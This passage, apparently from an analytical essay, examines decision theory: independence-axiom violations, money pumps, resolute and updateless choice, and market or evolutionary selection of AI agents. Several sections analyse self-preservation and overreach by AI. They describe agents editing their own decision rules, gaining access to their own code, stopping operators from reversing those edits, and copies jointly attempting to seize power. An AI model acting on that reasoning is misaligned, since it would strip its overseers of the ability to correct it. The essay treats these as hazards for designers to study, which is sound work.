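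The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested a milder policy in 1995, under which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This can help an agent that is indifferent between its remaining options or can't compare them. It doesn't help the p² agent, which clearly prefers the gamble.

The objection to acting against one's preferences depends on how much authority a preference between lotteries has. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the case against agents who violate independence relies on two incompatible views of that authority.

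Suppose first that the agent values lotteries for their own sake. On the last eleven tickets, it should then pursue the lottery it wants at that point, as the sophisticated agent does. But then it is hard to criticize the sophisticated agent for paying the fee. An agent with such values could even care so much about certainty that it prefers a sure prize to a lottery that pays more in every state.

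Suppose the agent values only outcomes and treats lotteries as means of getting them. Paying the fee is a mistake, because it makes every outcome worse. But there may be several reasonable ways to choose among risky means. The paper's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 for a coin toss that gives him 100 if it lands heads. Neither choice is clearly the better way to get cookies. Similarly, the gamble gives the p² agent more money on tickets 90 to 99, and the million gives it more on ticket 100. If neither is clearly the better means, the agent can take the million without being irrational, even though it currently prefers the gamble.

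The addict's position is different because addiction changes which outcomes they want. To stop as planned, they would have to act against the ends they have at that moment.

This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it gives the agent little reason to choose resolutely. The agent could also avoid the fee by turning down the offer at the start and then taking the gamble. Doing so would go against its initial preference for A over B, but on this view that preference has no more authority than the later one. So the argument shows that an agent may keep its Allais preferences and stick to its plan, but it doesn't show that the agent should.

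Before the draw, Machina's agent could guarantee itself a million by taking the million on the last eleven tickets, because tickets 1 to 89 already paid a million. Critics object that once the agent knows its ticket is one of the last eleven, it can no longer get anything from the other 89, so nothing on them can affect it. Machina's defenders can reply that this assumes separability, which is the point in dispute. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, although the critics' view is closer to how most people think about risks that are over.

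### What the agent has to remember

Unlike a separable agent, Machina's agent has to remember possibilities that no longer affect its prospects. Suppose n of the first 89 tickets would have paid $1 million and the rest nothing. On the last eleven tickets, the upgrade to $5 million still adds 0.01 to the value of the whole lottery, while losing the million on ticket 100 subtracts (2n + 21)/10,000. The agent therefore takes the million if n is 40 or more and gambles otherwise. Without a record of what the first 89 tickets would have paid, it can't tell which to do.

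McClennen's agent needs less memory if it foresaw the choice, because it only has to remember to take the million, not why. But if someone makes an offer it didn't plan for, it needs the same record to reconstruct the plan it would have made.

Both agents also need a starting point. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* objects that resolute choice requires a special time when the agent fixes its strategy. The p² agent may gamble if it counts only the risks it has faced since this morning, but may take the million if it counts those since last year. An AI system with complete logs could remember its past risks more easily than a person, but would still have to decide which of them count.

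### Updating to fit the plan

Under Hanany and Klibanoff's 2007 updating rule, the agent discards whichever probability distributions would make it prefer to abandon its plan.

The maxmin agent with the coin bet planned to turn down $40. If it hears "agree", it believes the chance of heads is q, so it discards the distributions with q below 0.40. If it hears "disagree", it believes the chance is 1 − q, so it discards those with q above 0.60. After either answer, the bet is worth $40 in the worst case, so the agent is willing to keep it.

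If the trader had planned to offer $45, the cut-offs would have been 0.45 and 0.55. The agent's beliefs about the urn would then depend on a price unrelated to the balls in it. This is easier to accept if we treat the remaining set as part of how the agent makes decisions rather than as its opinion about the urn. The agent would then need a separate record of its evidence for other uses, such as advising someone with a different plan. The infra-Bayesian update rule, used in some designs for worst-case AI agents, also keeps track of what the agent would have received in other branches.

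Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, tries to keep both separability and dynamic consistency by asking what the agent expects to learn. His example is an investor in a company testing a drug. She knows the chance of regular performance is 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 is divided between good and bad, and her preferences among investments follow Ellsberg's three-colour pattern. The standard argument assumes she expects to learn exactly whether the performance is bad. But she might think the company could also announce nothing. She could then prefer one investment after hearing "not bad" and the other after hearing nothing, so whichever she prefers today would match one of her later preferences.

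If she does expect to learn exactly whether the performance is bad, then her beliefs must take a form that rules out Ellsberg's pattern for these investments, as Hill proves. This form is essentially the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider require. Hill also shows that such an agent turns down information only if accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to receive.

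This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that an agent has a particular tree in mind. But in a money pump, the agent knows the whole tree in advance. Hill's agent would avoid exploitation by having no ambiguity aversion about the bets, so his reply doesn't show how an agent could stay averse to ambiguity about them when it knows exactly what news is coming.

### The case in *On The Independence Axiom*

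The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* uses resolute choice to argue that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. It is correct that independence isn't necessary, because the resolute p² agent violates the axiom and the traders in the money pumps above can't exploit it. But this doesn't mean that every agent that violates independence is safe from exploitation. The agent must be able to carry out its best plan, and the objections about preference and memory apply to it.

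The essay originally said that sophisticated choosers were also immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley pointed out in the comments that they can pay for something they could have kept for free, and the author agreed and added a correction. The p² agent makes this kind of avoidable payment when it pays 0.005 to cancel a later offer.

The correction also affects the essay's claim that dynamic consistency alone prevents exploitation. The author still counts sophisticated choosers as dynamically consistent because they always carry out the plans they make, but dynamic consistency in this sense does not prevent exploitation. A resolute chooser is safe because it can carry out the plan it likes best, even if a sophisticated chooser would reject that plan as unrealistic.

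The essay's defence of the Allais choices has a more basic problem. It argues that an agent with a large safety net can safely take more risk but, as one commenter noticed, Allais choosers do the opposite. They choose the safe option when the common part of the lotteries pays $1 million and the risky option when it pays nothing. An argument about protecting a guarantee, as in Buchak's theory, would fit these choices better.

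### Whether maximizing growth breaks the axiom

The essay's main example of an agent that violates independence without being exploitable comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by Ole Peters. In this approach, an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a fair coin toss either raises its wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average result is a 5% gain, but one win and one loss together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if it keeps playing it will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Under the theory, the agent should maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth when gains and losses multiply like this, and expected money when they add.

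The essay calls this agent a resolute chooser because it evaluates its whole future and then keeps to its strategy. Commenters objected that expected-utility agents also keep to their plans. To support giving up separability, the essay would need a case in which the agent sticks to its plan even though it would choose differently if it evaluated its remaining options afresh.

No such case arises for an agent that maximizes logarithmic growth. The logarithm of final wealth equals the logarithm of current wealth plus the logarithms of all future growth factors. Past gains and losses therefore add the same constant to every remaining option, so an agent that reconsiders its plan midway will always still favor it. The agent is both separable and dynamically consistent, so by Hammond's theorem it satisfies independence.

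A more direct proof is that maximizing Σ pᵢ ln(wᵢ), where wᵢ is final wealth, is the same as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. In the Allais problem, an agent that does this chooses B and D if it starts with more than about ten cents, and A and C if it starts with less, so it never chooses A and D.

The author replies that ergodicity economics differs from logarithmic utility because the quantity an agent should maximize under it depends on how wealth grows. Suppose the agent has $100 and can toss a fair coin that will leave it with either $150 or $60. It values the toss at $94.87 and refuses if it uses logarithms, but values it at $105 and accepts if it uses expected money. If it refuses when gains multiply and accepts when they add, it ranks the same lottery over final wealth below $100 in one case and above $100 in the other.

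Such an agent doesn't fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework because it lacks the single ranking of lotteries that independence assumes. If the way wealth grows counts as part of the outcome, the two tosses are different lotteries and the axiom does not relate them. The author claims that changing the common part of two lotteries from a process that multiplies wealth to one that adds to it could reverse the agent's preference. This would violate independence, but the essay gives no worked example, and it is unclear how the agent should rank a lottery that might lead to either process. One commenter argues that the theory instead violates completeness, because some lotteries have no common scale. This concern is reasonable, since growth is measured as a percentage per toss in one case and an amount of money per toss in the other.

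The essay also uses growth to defend Ellsberg's choices. It says that if the agent bets a fixed fraction f of its wealth, its growth rate is a concave function of the probability of winning, p, so uncertainty about p lowers the average. But the formula it gives,

g(p) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

is a straight line in p. Uncertainty about p therefore makes no difference to the average if the agent bets the same fraction whatever p is.

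The agent does better with the unknown urn if it can bet repeatedly at even odds on either colour, with each ball going back into the urn. It can learn which colour is more common and bet on that, whereas an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls offers no growth. If three-quarters of the balls turn out to be one colour, the agent's wealth can grow by about 14% per draw, so an agent that maximizes growth would choose the urn that most of Ellsberg's subjects avoid.

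## What such an agent would do if it could change itself

If an agent can edit its own decision rule and foresees that it will change its mind, it doesn't have to pay a trader to remove the tempting option. It can edit the rule so that it won't choose that option later. People constrain their later choices crudely, with contracts and locked savings accounts. An AI system with access to its own code might do so precisely, and then a preference that violates the independence axiom might not last in the form its designer intended.

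### Binding the successor

Take the sophisticated p² agent that holds a contract for a sure $1 million and expects a trader to offer it the gamble instead on the last eleven tickets. Suppose that before the draw it can rewrite its decision rule for free. It compares three options:

1. If it leaves its rule alone, it will accept the swap. It then in effect holds lottery B, which it values at 0.9901.
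2. If it becomes an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities, it will also accept the swap, because the gamble has an expected utility of 1.82. This is lottery B again.
3. If it installs a rule that refuses the swap, it holds lottery A, which it values at 1.

It therefore installs the refusal.

In the tree where tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing, the agent plans to gamble and will still want to when the time comes, so it has no reason to change itself. Its successor therefore acts like a resolute chooser: its choice on the last eleven tickets depends on what the other 89 would have paid, even though it knows it holds none of them.

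If the successor keeps its old preferences and only gains a rule against acting on them, it will still prefer the gamble on the last eleven tickets, and it will delete the rule if it can still edit itself. The original agent can foresee this, so it has to either remove the successor's ability to edit itself or also change the successor's preferences so that it wants the million, as Machina's agent does. Gustafsson's reply to resolute choosers applies here: an agent that replaces its preferences to avoid a loss has given up defending them. But the new preferences lead to choices that fit the old ranking of lotteries better than the old preferences did, so the agent has given up less than that reply suggests.

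### When the agent edits itself

Such an agent could turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer, a resolute agent that still violates the axiom, or an updateless agent, which acts on the policy it would have chosen before receiving its evidence. The result depends largely on what the agent knows when it makes the change.

If the agent already knows which decision tree it is in, it binds itself to the plan it likes best in that tree. Doing this in both trees produces the Allais choices, so the agent becomes a resolute one that violates the independence axiom.

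Now suppose it edits itself earlier, when a fair coin has yet to decide which tree it will face. Each policy for the last eleven tickets is then a single lottery, and the p² agent values them as follows:

| If tickets 1–89 pay $1 million | If tickets 1–89 pay nothing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the million | Take the million | 0.3080 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0.3070 |
| Take the million | Gamble | 0.3050 |
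| Gamble | Take the million | 0.3050 |

The Allais policy, in the third row, ties for last. The agent does best by binding itself to take the million in both trees. If the first tree's chance of coming up were below about 44%, the agent would do best by binding itself to gamble in both. As long as each tree has some chance of coming up, the Allais policy is never the best.

An expected-utility maximizer could have picked either of the winning policies, because with r(p) = p² a lottery's value is a convex function of its probabilities. For any such rule, the best available policy is always a best policy for some expected-utility maximizer. We get that maximizer's utilities by multiplying each step up in utility by the chance, under the best policy, of getting at least that far. These are Machina's local utilities, up to scale. Under the policy in the first row, the chance of at least $1 million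 is 0.555 and the chance of $5 million is zero, so the adjusted utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 0.555 and 0.555. A maximizer with these utilities takes the $1 million in both trees.

An agent that edits itself early, and knows every problem it might face and how likely each one is, could therefore turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer without losing anything. The three kinds of successor behave differently when they face a problem that the original agent overlooked. The maximizer applies its adjusted utilities, whether or not they suit the new problem. The resolute agent makes a new plan based on its current situation. The updateless agent uses its original probabilities to work out what it would have chosen if it had considered the problem at the start.

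Self-interest alone does not make the agent fully updateless. If it can edit itself only after learning that its ticket is one of the last eleven, it already prefers the gamble, so it has no reason to become an agent that takes the million. Editing itself makes its choices consistent from that moment on, but those choices still depend on what it had learned before the edit.

### Which agents are stable

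An agent is reflectively stable if, by its own standards, it has no reason to change its decision rule. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant argued that "reflectively stable agents are updateless" and that expected utility theory is therefore a mistake. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for the theory assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the worlds where it would have observed something else.

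Another answer in the same discussion defends the usual focus on expected-utility maximizers because they may be close to stable under self-modification. It adds that aligning an agent is hard without knowing which of its properties will last.

Each answer is right about a different kind of problem. If a tree contains only chance events and the agent's own choices, an expected-utility maximizer will want to do later what it planned at the start, so it has no reason to change itself. It may have a reason if others can predict what it will do. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver can tell that the traveller will pay $100 on reaching the city. A maximizer that considers only what can still happen won't pay once it is in the city, so the driver leaves it in the desert. To avoid this, it would bind itself in advance to pay if it could.

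### A couple who share their luck

Garrabrant also gives an example where updatelessness and a violation of independence go together. Alice and Bob are choosing a city to live in. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston more strongly, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would be wonderful for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan already favours Bob in the more likely case.

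Garrabrant calls the rule behind this geometric rationality. It takes an expected utility for each set of preferences and ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the results. With two sets that count equally, this is the same as ranking by their product. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 |

On their own, Boston scores 0.15 and Atlanta 0.10. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice 0.6 and Bob 0.82, for a score of 0.49. Falling back on Boston gives them 0.5 and 0.86, for a score of 0.43. Mixing both options with the same chance of California reverses the couple's preference between Atlanta and Boston, which violates the independence axiom.

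If the job falls through, a couple who considered only what could still happen would pay to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant's couple go to Atlanta, even if they never discussed it, because they do what they would have agreed to beforehand.

This is easy to accept as a bargain between two people, because Alice gave Bob the benefit of the 80% and got Atlanta in return. It is less convincing for an agent with a single goal, like the p² agent, which owes nobody anything if it draws one of the last eleven tickets. Garrabrant thinks individuals can reasonably treat their own conflicting preferences this way, and an AI system that balances several users' interests would also resemble the couple.

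Even the couple could hand the decision to an expected-utility maximizer. If they weighted Alice's utility by 1/0.6 and Bob's by 1/0.82 from the start and maximized the weighted sum, Atlanta would score 1.79 and Boston 1.20 after the job fell through, so they would keep the agreement without considering California again.

### Do updateless agents violate independence?

The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* uses Garrabrant's argument to suggest that the most reflectively stable agents may violate the axiom. It interprets the axiom as requiring agents to evaluate each branch separately after learning which one is real. Updateless agents evaluate the whole policy at once, so the essay counts them as violators.

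One commenter on the essay replies that an updateless agent violates only a "common sense" version of independence. Its action in one branch can look wrong to someone who considers that branch alone, but the agent can still satisfy the axiom when it ranks policies.

A standard puzzle called counterfactual mugging supports the reply. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails and considers only what can still happen keeps its money. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. This agent cares about a branch that never happened, but it still obeys the axiom over policies because it values them by ordinary expected value.

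Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, writes in the comments that the theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. Two months before proposing it, Dai had pointed out that uncertainty about who or where one is does not satisfy independence. But in the first write-up, the agent still maximized expected utility over uncertainty about mathematics. Dai called that a temporary placeholder and believes the problem is still open.

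The essay conflates two properties that can occur separately: whether the agent goes on caring about branches it has ruled out, and whether it weights outcomes simply by their probabilities. Updatelessness removes the money-pump argument for independence, since a money pump works only on an agent that stops caring about those branches, but it doesn't provide a reason to violate the axiom. An updateless agent also chooses only one policy, from one set of starting probabilities. As the table of four policies shows, its behaviour may then match an expected-utility maximizer's, even if it would rank lotteries differently from any such maximizer when starting from other probabilities.

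### Whether an agent owes its past self anything

All of this gives the agent at the start a reason to bind its successor, but it doesn't follow that an unbound agent ought to keep to the plan. DiGiovanni argues against that inference in an essay that draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, an agent today and the same agent tomorrow are two decision-makers who share values but have different evidence, and each should do what is best given its own evidence. If their combined choices lead to a sure loss, neither has necessarily made a mistake, because neither chose the whole sequence.

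DiGiovanni distinguishes binding a later agent from merely intending that it act a certain way. If the earlier agent can determine what the later one does, it should, and it needs no special decision theory to justify doing so. But an intention alone doesn't bind the later agent, which has no more duty to honour it than other people have to follow a social norm because someone has endorsed it.

Joe Carlsmith asks why the hitchhiker, who would set up a costly device to force himself to pay, doesn't skip the device and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with another case, in which the hitchhiker's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, finds him safe in the city with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because burning the money can't make her son any safer than he already is.

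This seems right about what follows from caring only about the future, though someone who accepts updatelessness will say it assumes their view is false. For self-modifying agents, the two sides predict much the same behaviour, because editing code is binding in DiGiovanni's sense. They differ over agents that cannot edit themselves reliably. DiGiovanni worries that such agents will overestimate how much their intentions achieve, and will suffer the drawbacks of a commitment without getting its benefits. A p² agent would be in that position if it only resolved to take the million and then gambled anyway.

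### Many small bets

Repeated gambles put a second pressure on the agent's preferences. In 1963 Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. The series has an expected gain of $5,000 and less than one chance in 2,000 of losing money.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer can't have both preferences if it would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Whatever the first 99 tosses bring, such an agent would rather skip the last one, so it prefers 99 tosses to 100. The same reasoning applies to each earlier toss, so the agent would refuse the whole series.

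The p² agent can have both preferences, as Thoma shows. Let its utility be linear in dollars. It values one toss at −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25. Two tosses give −$200, $100 or $400, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, so it values them at

−200 + 0.75² × 300 + 0.25² × 300 = −$12.50.

Longer series turn positive:

| Number of tosses | Expected gain | Value to the p² agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
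| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 |

The agent values a lottery by the worse of two draws, so its discount for risk grows with the typical gap between draws, which is proportional to the square root of the number of tosses. The expected gain is proportional to the number of tosses. The agent therefore values n tosses at roughly 50n − 85√n dollars, and the first term dominates when n is large.

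This gives the agent a much stronger reason to edit itself than the trader's swap did. If the hundred tosses come one at a time, a sophisticated p² agent knows that it will refuse the last one, because that toss on its own is worth −$25 to it. It will refuse the one before for the same reason, and so on back to the first, which leaves it with nothing. If it binds itself to accept every toss, it gets a series it values at $4,155.

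The successor looks almost risk-neutral about small bets. It would refuse to risk $100 on a single toss even for a possible win of $299, but with 99 of Samuelson's tosses already in its plan, it will take that risk on another toss for a possible win of about $106.

Wilkinson points out in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that this kind of argument depends on resolute choice, which is controversial, and has many exceptions. A risk-averse agent can still differ from a risk-neutral one when two options have the same expected value, when the stakes are unusually high, or when few decisions remain. A p² agent with 99 small tosses in its plan would still demand more than $2.99 million before risking $1 million on a coin toss, because the small tosses do almost nothing to offset a loss of that size.

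A p² agent also needs many repetitions before it prefers a long shot. In Wilkinson's example, the agent chooses repeatedly between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101 people. By the p² formula, it prefers the gamble only after roughly 320,000 repetitions. Wilkinson reports that eleven are enough, but at eleven the agent values the sure option at 11 cures and the gamble at about 1.1.

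Repetition doesn't make the original refusal a mistake either. Stefánsson (2018) argues that the strongest argument that such moderate risk aversion is irrational rests on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion should doubt.

### Many copies

An AI system might face the same situation all at once, as many copies running in parallel. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training cautious AI systems, describes an argument by Wilkinson that if each copy faces its own independent bet, the copies may all prefer that every copy accepts rather than that every copy refuses. They could agree to accept, or each could accept because it reasons that identical copies will decide as it does.

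If a hundred copies of the p² agent were each offered one of Samuelson's tosses, and they cared about their combined winnings, they would value accepting together at $4,155. A copy that cared only about its own winnings would still value its toss at −$25.

The tosses also have to be independent. If a single coin settled all hundred bets, the copies would win $20,000 or lose $10,000 together, and the p² agent values that at −$2,500. A shared gamble like this gets worse in proportion to the number of copies. An attempt by all the copies to seize power together would be more like the single coin than a hundred separate ones, so the many-copies argument gives them little reason to join it.

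### What a designer could expect to last

Forethought concludes that rank-dependent agents might reason that they should abandon their caution, because others can exploit them and because of the arguments from repetition and copies. It recommends CARA, an expected-utility rule that it considers immune to both problems. The worry about rank-dependent agents is justified, but it applies far more to some of their dispositions than to others.

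A p² agent that could edit itself would have reason to stop paying traders to cancel offers, stop avoiding free information, and start accepting small, independent bets with a positive expected gain. A designer therefore could not rely on it to turn down each minor risk as it came up, such as each slightly unsafe shortcut in a long series of tasks. The agent would have no such reason to stop disliking a single enormous gamble, or a risk that all its copies share. It would also keep its preference for plans with a guaranteed minimum, but it would apply that preference to its future as a whole, so its behaviour in any one case would depend on what else it expected to happen. Testing the agent on isolated gambles would therefore be a poor guide to its successor's behaviour.

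The incentive to edit itself is a hazard, because an agent that would gain by binding its successor also has a reason to get access to its own code and to stop anyone, including its operators, from reversing the change later. An expected-utility maximizer facing the same draws and coin tosses has no such reason. A designer who wanted rank-dependent caution could reduce the incentive by building an agent that evaluates whole policies from the start, since it would already follow the plan the edit was meant to secure.

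## Whether competition and training would remove violations

An agent that never edits its own decision rule may still lose it, because developers retrain or drop models that do badly, and customers stop paying for them. The argument that capable AI systems will end up maximizing expected utility, because traders can exploit any other kind of agent, depends largely on this pressure. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2007 and 2008, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. It assumes that being exploitable makes an agent less capable, and that developers trying to make AI systems capable will therefore remove the weakness.

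### The premises of the argument

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) splits this argument into three claims and rejects each one. The claims are that a money pump supports every axiom, that advanced AI will be immune to money pumps, and that calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer helps us predict its behaviour. The third fails because any behaviour maximizes some expected utility if we can describe the outcomes however we like. To make useful predictions, we also need a view of what AI systems will value.

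The first claim fails because nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and still pay a penny when the chance is 0.01% or smaller. The agent gets some extra safety for its penny, so it does not suffer a sure loss, even though paying looks foolish. The lack of a money pump for continuity doesn't help the p² agent, because Bales accepts that there are money pumps for the other three axioms, including independence.

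The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom Bales cites, also doubts the money pump for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between either of them and B. It might swap A for B and then B for A−. Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer A− to B. Gustafsson's defence of independence assumes completeness, so it doesn't apply to such agents either. But the p² agent has complete preferences, and to protect itself with a policy it would have to take the million while preferring the gamble.

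Thornley also objects to the claim that "coherence theorems" prove the prediction. None of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses. Money-pump arguments come closer, but philosophers use them to show that certain preferences are irrational. Predicting what an AI will do also requires the claim that developers or competition will remove those preferences.

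### Exploitable and exploited

Vulnerability to a money pump does an agent no harm if nobody exploits it. Bales argues that anyone able to set up a money pump usually has other methods, such as lies, threats or better information, that also work on expected-utility maximizers. But Bales allows that ordinary events could sometimes lead an agent through a harmful sequence of choices without any exploiter, and that access to an AI's source code might make exploitation easier.

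A rough calculation suggests that the pressure to remove violations could be weak. The sophisticated p² agent loses at most about 1% of the stakes to the Allais money pump. If it met a trader running this pump in one decision out of a thousand, it would lose at most about 0.001% of the stakes per decision. A developer who tests a model on 10,000 pass-or-fail tasks can have a standard error of half a percentage point, which is 500 times as large. The loss would matter more for an agent that traded constantly with well-informed opponents.

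Removing the weakness also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, and exact expected-utility maximization is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed model of the world. If an AI trains its own successor, a successor whose preferences satisfy independence may also pay for things the original doesn't want. The p² agent, for example, would rather pay the trader's fee than have an expected-utility maximizer choose for it.

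Bales also points to successful institutions that remain exploitable. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle in which one majority prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Boards still survive in competitive industries. This evidence is only suggestive, since a board can protect itself with rules against reopening old decisions.

The evidence from animals is mixed. Bales cites a claim that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, which would suggest that intelligence can lead to more violations. But *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) cites experiments in which rats violated independence in much the same way as people.

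Bales ends with the weaker prediction that optimization will push AI systems to avoid exploitation mainly in situations that they often meet and where someone is likely to exploit them. This seems right, and it is compatible with an agent that violates independence only in rare, very large gambles.

### Competition among traders

The money pumps assume a single trader who sets the terms. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) shows what changes when traders compete. A consumer has 3, 2 and 1 units of a good to use on three successive days. On day 1 it values its consumption at ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), so it treats days 2 and 3 alike. On day 2 it values the rest at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so it favours day 2 over day 3. It doesn't foresee this change.

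| Units for days 1, 2 and 3 | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader leaves the consumer with less on every day. Competing traders have to offer better prices, so the consumer ends up with only what it had at the start.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive economy no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves it with strictly less than it began with. This holds whatever the consumer believes about its own future behaviour, provided its preferences are time-separable, meaning that it adds up a separate value for each date. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that transaction costs make such losses possible, but only for consumers who mispredict their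 own behaviour.

Competition does not protect the consumer from every bad result. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of consumption for days 1, 2 and 3, and ends with 3, 2 and 1. On all three days, it prefers the original bundle to the final one. This happens even if it predicts its own choices correctly, because on day 1 it can't stop itself from later moving consumption to day 2.

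The theorem is about preferences that change with time, but some of its reasoning also applies to violations of independence. The sophisticated p² agent paid a trader to cancel a later offer. If many traders could make that offer, paying one of them would not stop the others. The agent would need a contract that bound it to refuse, and competition among sellers would push the price of the contract down to the cost of providing it. Without a contract, the agent would pay no fee but would end up with lottery B instead of A.

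A trader in a real market would rarely make the offer, because it means giving up a 10/11 chance of $5 million in return for $1 million, an average loss of about $3.5 million. If instead every bet sells at fair odds, and the p² agent's utility is linear or concave in money, the agent insures itself fully and refuses every further bet, both before and after any news. Nobody can money-pump it because it never changes its mind.

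### Which investors survive

An agent that nobody exploits could still fall behind others by investing badly. Economists have long argued that irrational investors eventually lose their wealth in markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works out when this is true in economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. In these economies, whether an investor's share of consumption shrinks to nothing in the long run depends only on the investor's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitude to risk.

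For example, suppose a fair coin decides each period's payoffs, and one investor thinks heads has a 60% chance. With logarithmic utility, that investor's consumption shrinks by about 2% per period on average relative to that of an equally patient investor with correct beliefs. Greater patience can offset this. If the mistaken investor discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per period and the other by 0.97, the two effects almost exactly cancel.

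We can infer little about violations of independence from this result, because every investor in the model maximizes expected utility. *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016) lists this assumption along with complete markets and limits on the economy's total resources. Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can matter and investors with accurate beliefs may not win.

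*Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2014) models a market where ambiguity-averse investors trade with expected-utility maximizers. The ambiguity-averse investors follow the smooth model, in which a concave function φ represents their dislike of ambiguity. All investors have correct beliefs and are equally patient. They can trade claims on the events they observe, but not on which distribution produced those events.

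If investors can eventually learn the distribution, or if the economy's total resources are certain, ambiguity-averse investors survive but have no lasting effect on prices. If the ambiguity persists and total resources are uncertain, the result depends on φ. Ambiguity-averse investors disappear if their aversion stays constant or increases as they become better off. They survive and drive the expected-utility maximizers out of the market if their aversion decreases fast enough, which means that −φ‴/φ″ is at least twice −φ″/φ′. The square-root function from the red-ball bet satisfies this condition, since the two sides are 3/(2y) and 1/y.

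Ambiguity aversion makes an investor act as if its beliefs were wrong, which costs it wealth, but it can also make the investor save more. Guerdjikova and Sciubba explain that if aversion falls as wealth rises, the extra saving is strongest when wealth is close to zero, which keeps the investor from losing all its wealth.

Maxmin investors do worse. According to Beker, Scott Condie showed in 2008 that they survive alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs only if they are fully insured, and even then they don't affect prices. Guerdijkova and Sciubba note that this comparison was uneven, because only the maximizers knew the true distribution.

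So markets don't reliably favour expected utility, even over an infinite future. These models describe investors who own their wealth and reinvest it. They could apply to an autonomous trading system that keeps its profits, but most AI systems own nothing and stay in use only if a developer chooses to keep them.

### When selection favours breaking the axiom

Biological selection can favour choices that no expected-utility maximizer would make for its own sake. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that this can happen when individuals share some of their risks. Okasha gives Robson's example of two gambles over numbers of offspring:

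- **Shared:** one fair coin gives everyone 9 offspring or everyone 1, so in the long run the population multiplies by √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation.
- **Separate:** each individual tosses its own coin for 8.5 or 1, so a large population multiplies by (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 every generation.

After ten generations, five of them lucky, one ancestor has about 59,000 descendants under the shared gamble and about 5.8 million under the separate one. Yet the shared gamble gives each individual the same chance of winning and a larger prize, 9 offspring instead of 8.5. An expected-utility maximizer that cares only about its own number of offspring will therefore always choose the shared gamble, and its type will die out.

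Okasha explains how other biologists and economists have restored expected utility by changing what counts as an outcome. In their approach, each individual cares about its number of offspring divided by the population average, so 9 offspring are worth less when everyone else also has 9. If individuals can randomize, the type that grows fastest picks the shared gamble about 7% of the time. Once that type has taken over, both gambles have an expected relative value of 1, so an individual that maximizes expected relative offspring gains nothing by choosing differently.

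This reply makes the behaviour consistent with the axiom, but it requires a creature to track how everyone else is doing. Okasha thinks this may be too hard for most organisms. If so, evolution would produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and violate the axiom. The result also depends on the model. In the continuous-time model of *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, the part of the optimal rule that deals with environmental variation is an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

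An AI system would face similar selection if a firm ran many copies and used their profits to run more. Copies using a strategy that made them all win or lose together could then multiply more slowly than copies with separate risks and a lower average profit. A developer who simply keeps the model with the highest average score would not create this pressure.

### What training rewards

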